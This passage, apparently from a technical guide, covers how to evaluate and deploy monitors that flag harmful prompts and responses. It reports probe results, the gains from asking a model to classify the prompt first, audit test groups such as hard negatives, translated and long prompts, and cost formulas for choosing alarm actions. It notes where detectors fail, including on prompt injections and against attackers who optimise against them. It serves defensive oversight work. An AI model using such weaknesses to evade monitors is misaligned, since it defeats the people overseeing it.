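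Researchers can estimate this kind of failure in advance by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets and four language models. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and testing, gave AUROCs 8 to 16.5 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than this method did.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

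Since models can recognise harmful prompts when asked, a probe might work better if it reads the hidden state after the model has been asked whether the prompt is harmful. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) tested this by appending a 29-token instruction to each prompt, telling the model to begin its response by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The service then generates the response from the original prompt alone, so the user's answer doesn't change.

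David and Fomin tested each of nine collections of malicious prompts with a probe that had not seen that collection in training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. The table shows the average detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
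| Instruction with the labels "A" and "B" | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Instruction with the labels "malicious" and "benign" | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

The meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the act of classifying improves the ranking, whatever the labels mean. For Llama, however, the meaningless labels lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, another case where AUROC would mislead an operator. Part of Gemma's improvement came from adding any instruction at all, since an instruction only to read carefully raised detection by 17 points.

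This is an improvement on unfamiliar data, but the best probe still misses half of the malicious prompts. The results also vary widely between collections. On Mosscap, a collection of prompt injections, the instruction lowered detection for Qwen from 14.9% to 0.5%. The 1% thresholds appear to come from the test prompts, so an operator who has to set the threshold beforehand may do worse. David and Fomin did not test multi-turn conversations or tool output, and they do not claim that the probe recognises harm itself.

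### What an audit should include

An audit should report each kind of case separately, because an average can hide a group with many false alarms. In Gao's tests with planted instructions, a detector that used only text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall. All its false alarms came from tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14%. An auditor should test at least these five kinds of cases:

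- **Ordinary traffic.** A random sample of at least 3,000 exchanges can support a claim of 0.1% false alarms if the detector flags none of them. When harmful responses are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so reviewers can measure the false-alarm rate by checking only the flagged cases.
- **Hard negatives.** These should include harmless prompts with alarming words, harmless requests on dangerous topics, and harmless requests in jailbreak format. A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another. The entropy signal did worse than guessing on hard negatives despite high scores elsewhere.
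- **Refusals of harmful requests.** These are harmless cases for an output alarm. Mishra and colleagues found that a probe reading the end of the prompt typically flagged 94% of the harmful requests that a model refused but only 18% of those it answered. The labels need checking too. Of 135 replies that simple phrase matching had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Matched safe and harmful responses to the same prompt can also reveal a monitor that relies on the prompt, as HaloGuard 2.0 did at first.
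- **Other languages.** Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations. With easy harmless prompts, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives, it was 0.993 in French, 0.931 in Hindi, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain all of this, because Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation quality but scored 0.791 and 0.981.
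- **Long contexts.** The audit needs both long harmless prompts and long prompts with a short harmful passage, because the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested could fail badly on either.

The auditor should also include harmful responses for each group, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Attackers who know about a detector can optimise against it, so its error rates on a fixed test set may not hold for their attacks.

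### Choosing what an alarm does

The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. The service can refuse, pause the display while a second detector checks the case, or escalate it without pausing.

To compare these options, let the cost of wrongly refusing one harmless response be 1, and let $H$ be the harm of one harmful response on the same scale. If $q$ is the chance that a flagged response is harmful, the expected costs are:

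| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let the response continue | $qH$ |
| Refuse | $1-q$ |
| Pause and escalate | $c + w + q(1-d)H + (1-q)f$ |
| Escalate without pausing | $c + q(1-d+ds)H + (1-q)f$ |

Here $c$ is the cost of the second check and $w$ is the cost of the delay. The second detector has a detection rate of $d$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$ on flagged cases, and $s$ is the share of the harm that occurs before an unpaused check finishes. Suppose that $c$, $w$ and $f$ are all 0.01, $d$ is 90% and $s$ is 20%:

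| Action | $q$ = 1/600, $H$ = 10 | $q$ = 1/600, $H$ = 1,000 | $q$ = 90%, $H$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the response continue | 0.017 | 1.67 | 900 |
| Refuse | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| Pause and escalate | 0.032 | 0.20 | 90 |
| Escalate without pausing | 0.025 | 0.49 | 252 |

When an alarm is weak, it is best to let the response continue if the possible harm is mild and to pause it if the possible harm is serious. Refusing immediately is best when the alarm is very likely to be correct.

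An operator can choose a threshold in the same way. Gao's formula multiplies the detection rate by the benefit of a correct alarm, then subtracts the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm, and the cost of running the monitor. In the million exchanges, moving from the 1% to the 5% threshold catches about 24 more harmful responses and causes about 40,000 more false alarms. If every alarm leads to a refusal, the move is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful response outweighs about 1,660 wrongful refusals. With pausing and the costs above, it is worthwhile once $H$ exceeds about 55. The real break-even values are higher because alarms after the onset prevent less than the full harm.

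Different thresholds can also trigger different actions. Bista and colleagues send emails flagged at a 10% false-alarm limit to an analyst and those flagged at 1% to a specialist, and they automatically block those flagged at 0.5%. With a million harmless exchanges, a 10% limit could send 100,000 to human reviewers, so a large service would need much stricter limits.

An alarm may not be worthwhile even if it triggers a milder action. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots and compared two responses to an alarm: stopping and resetting the robot, or running a scripted recovery. The recovery cut the excess penalty from alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but the monitors still did not improve results overall. In five of eight combinations of monitor and action, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new cases.
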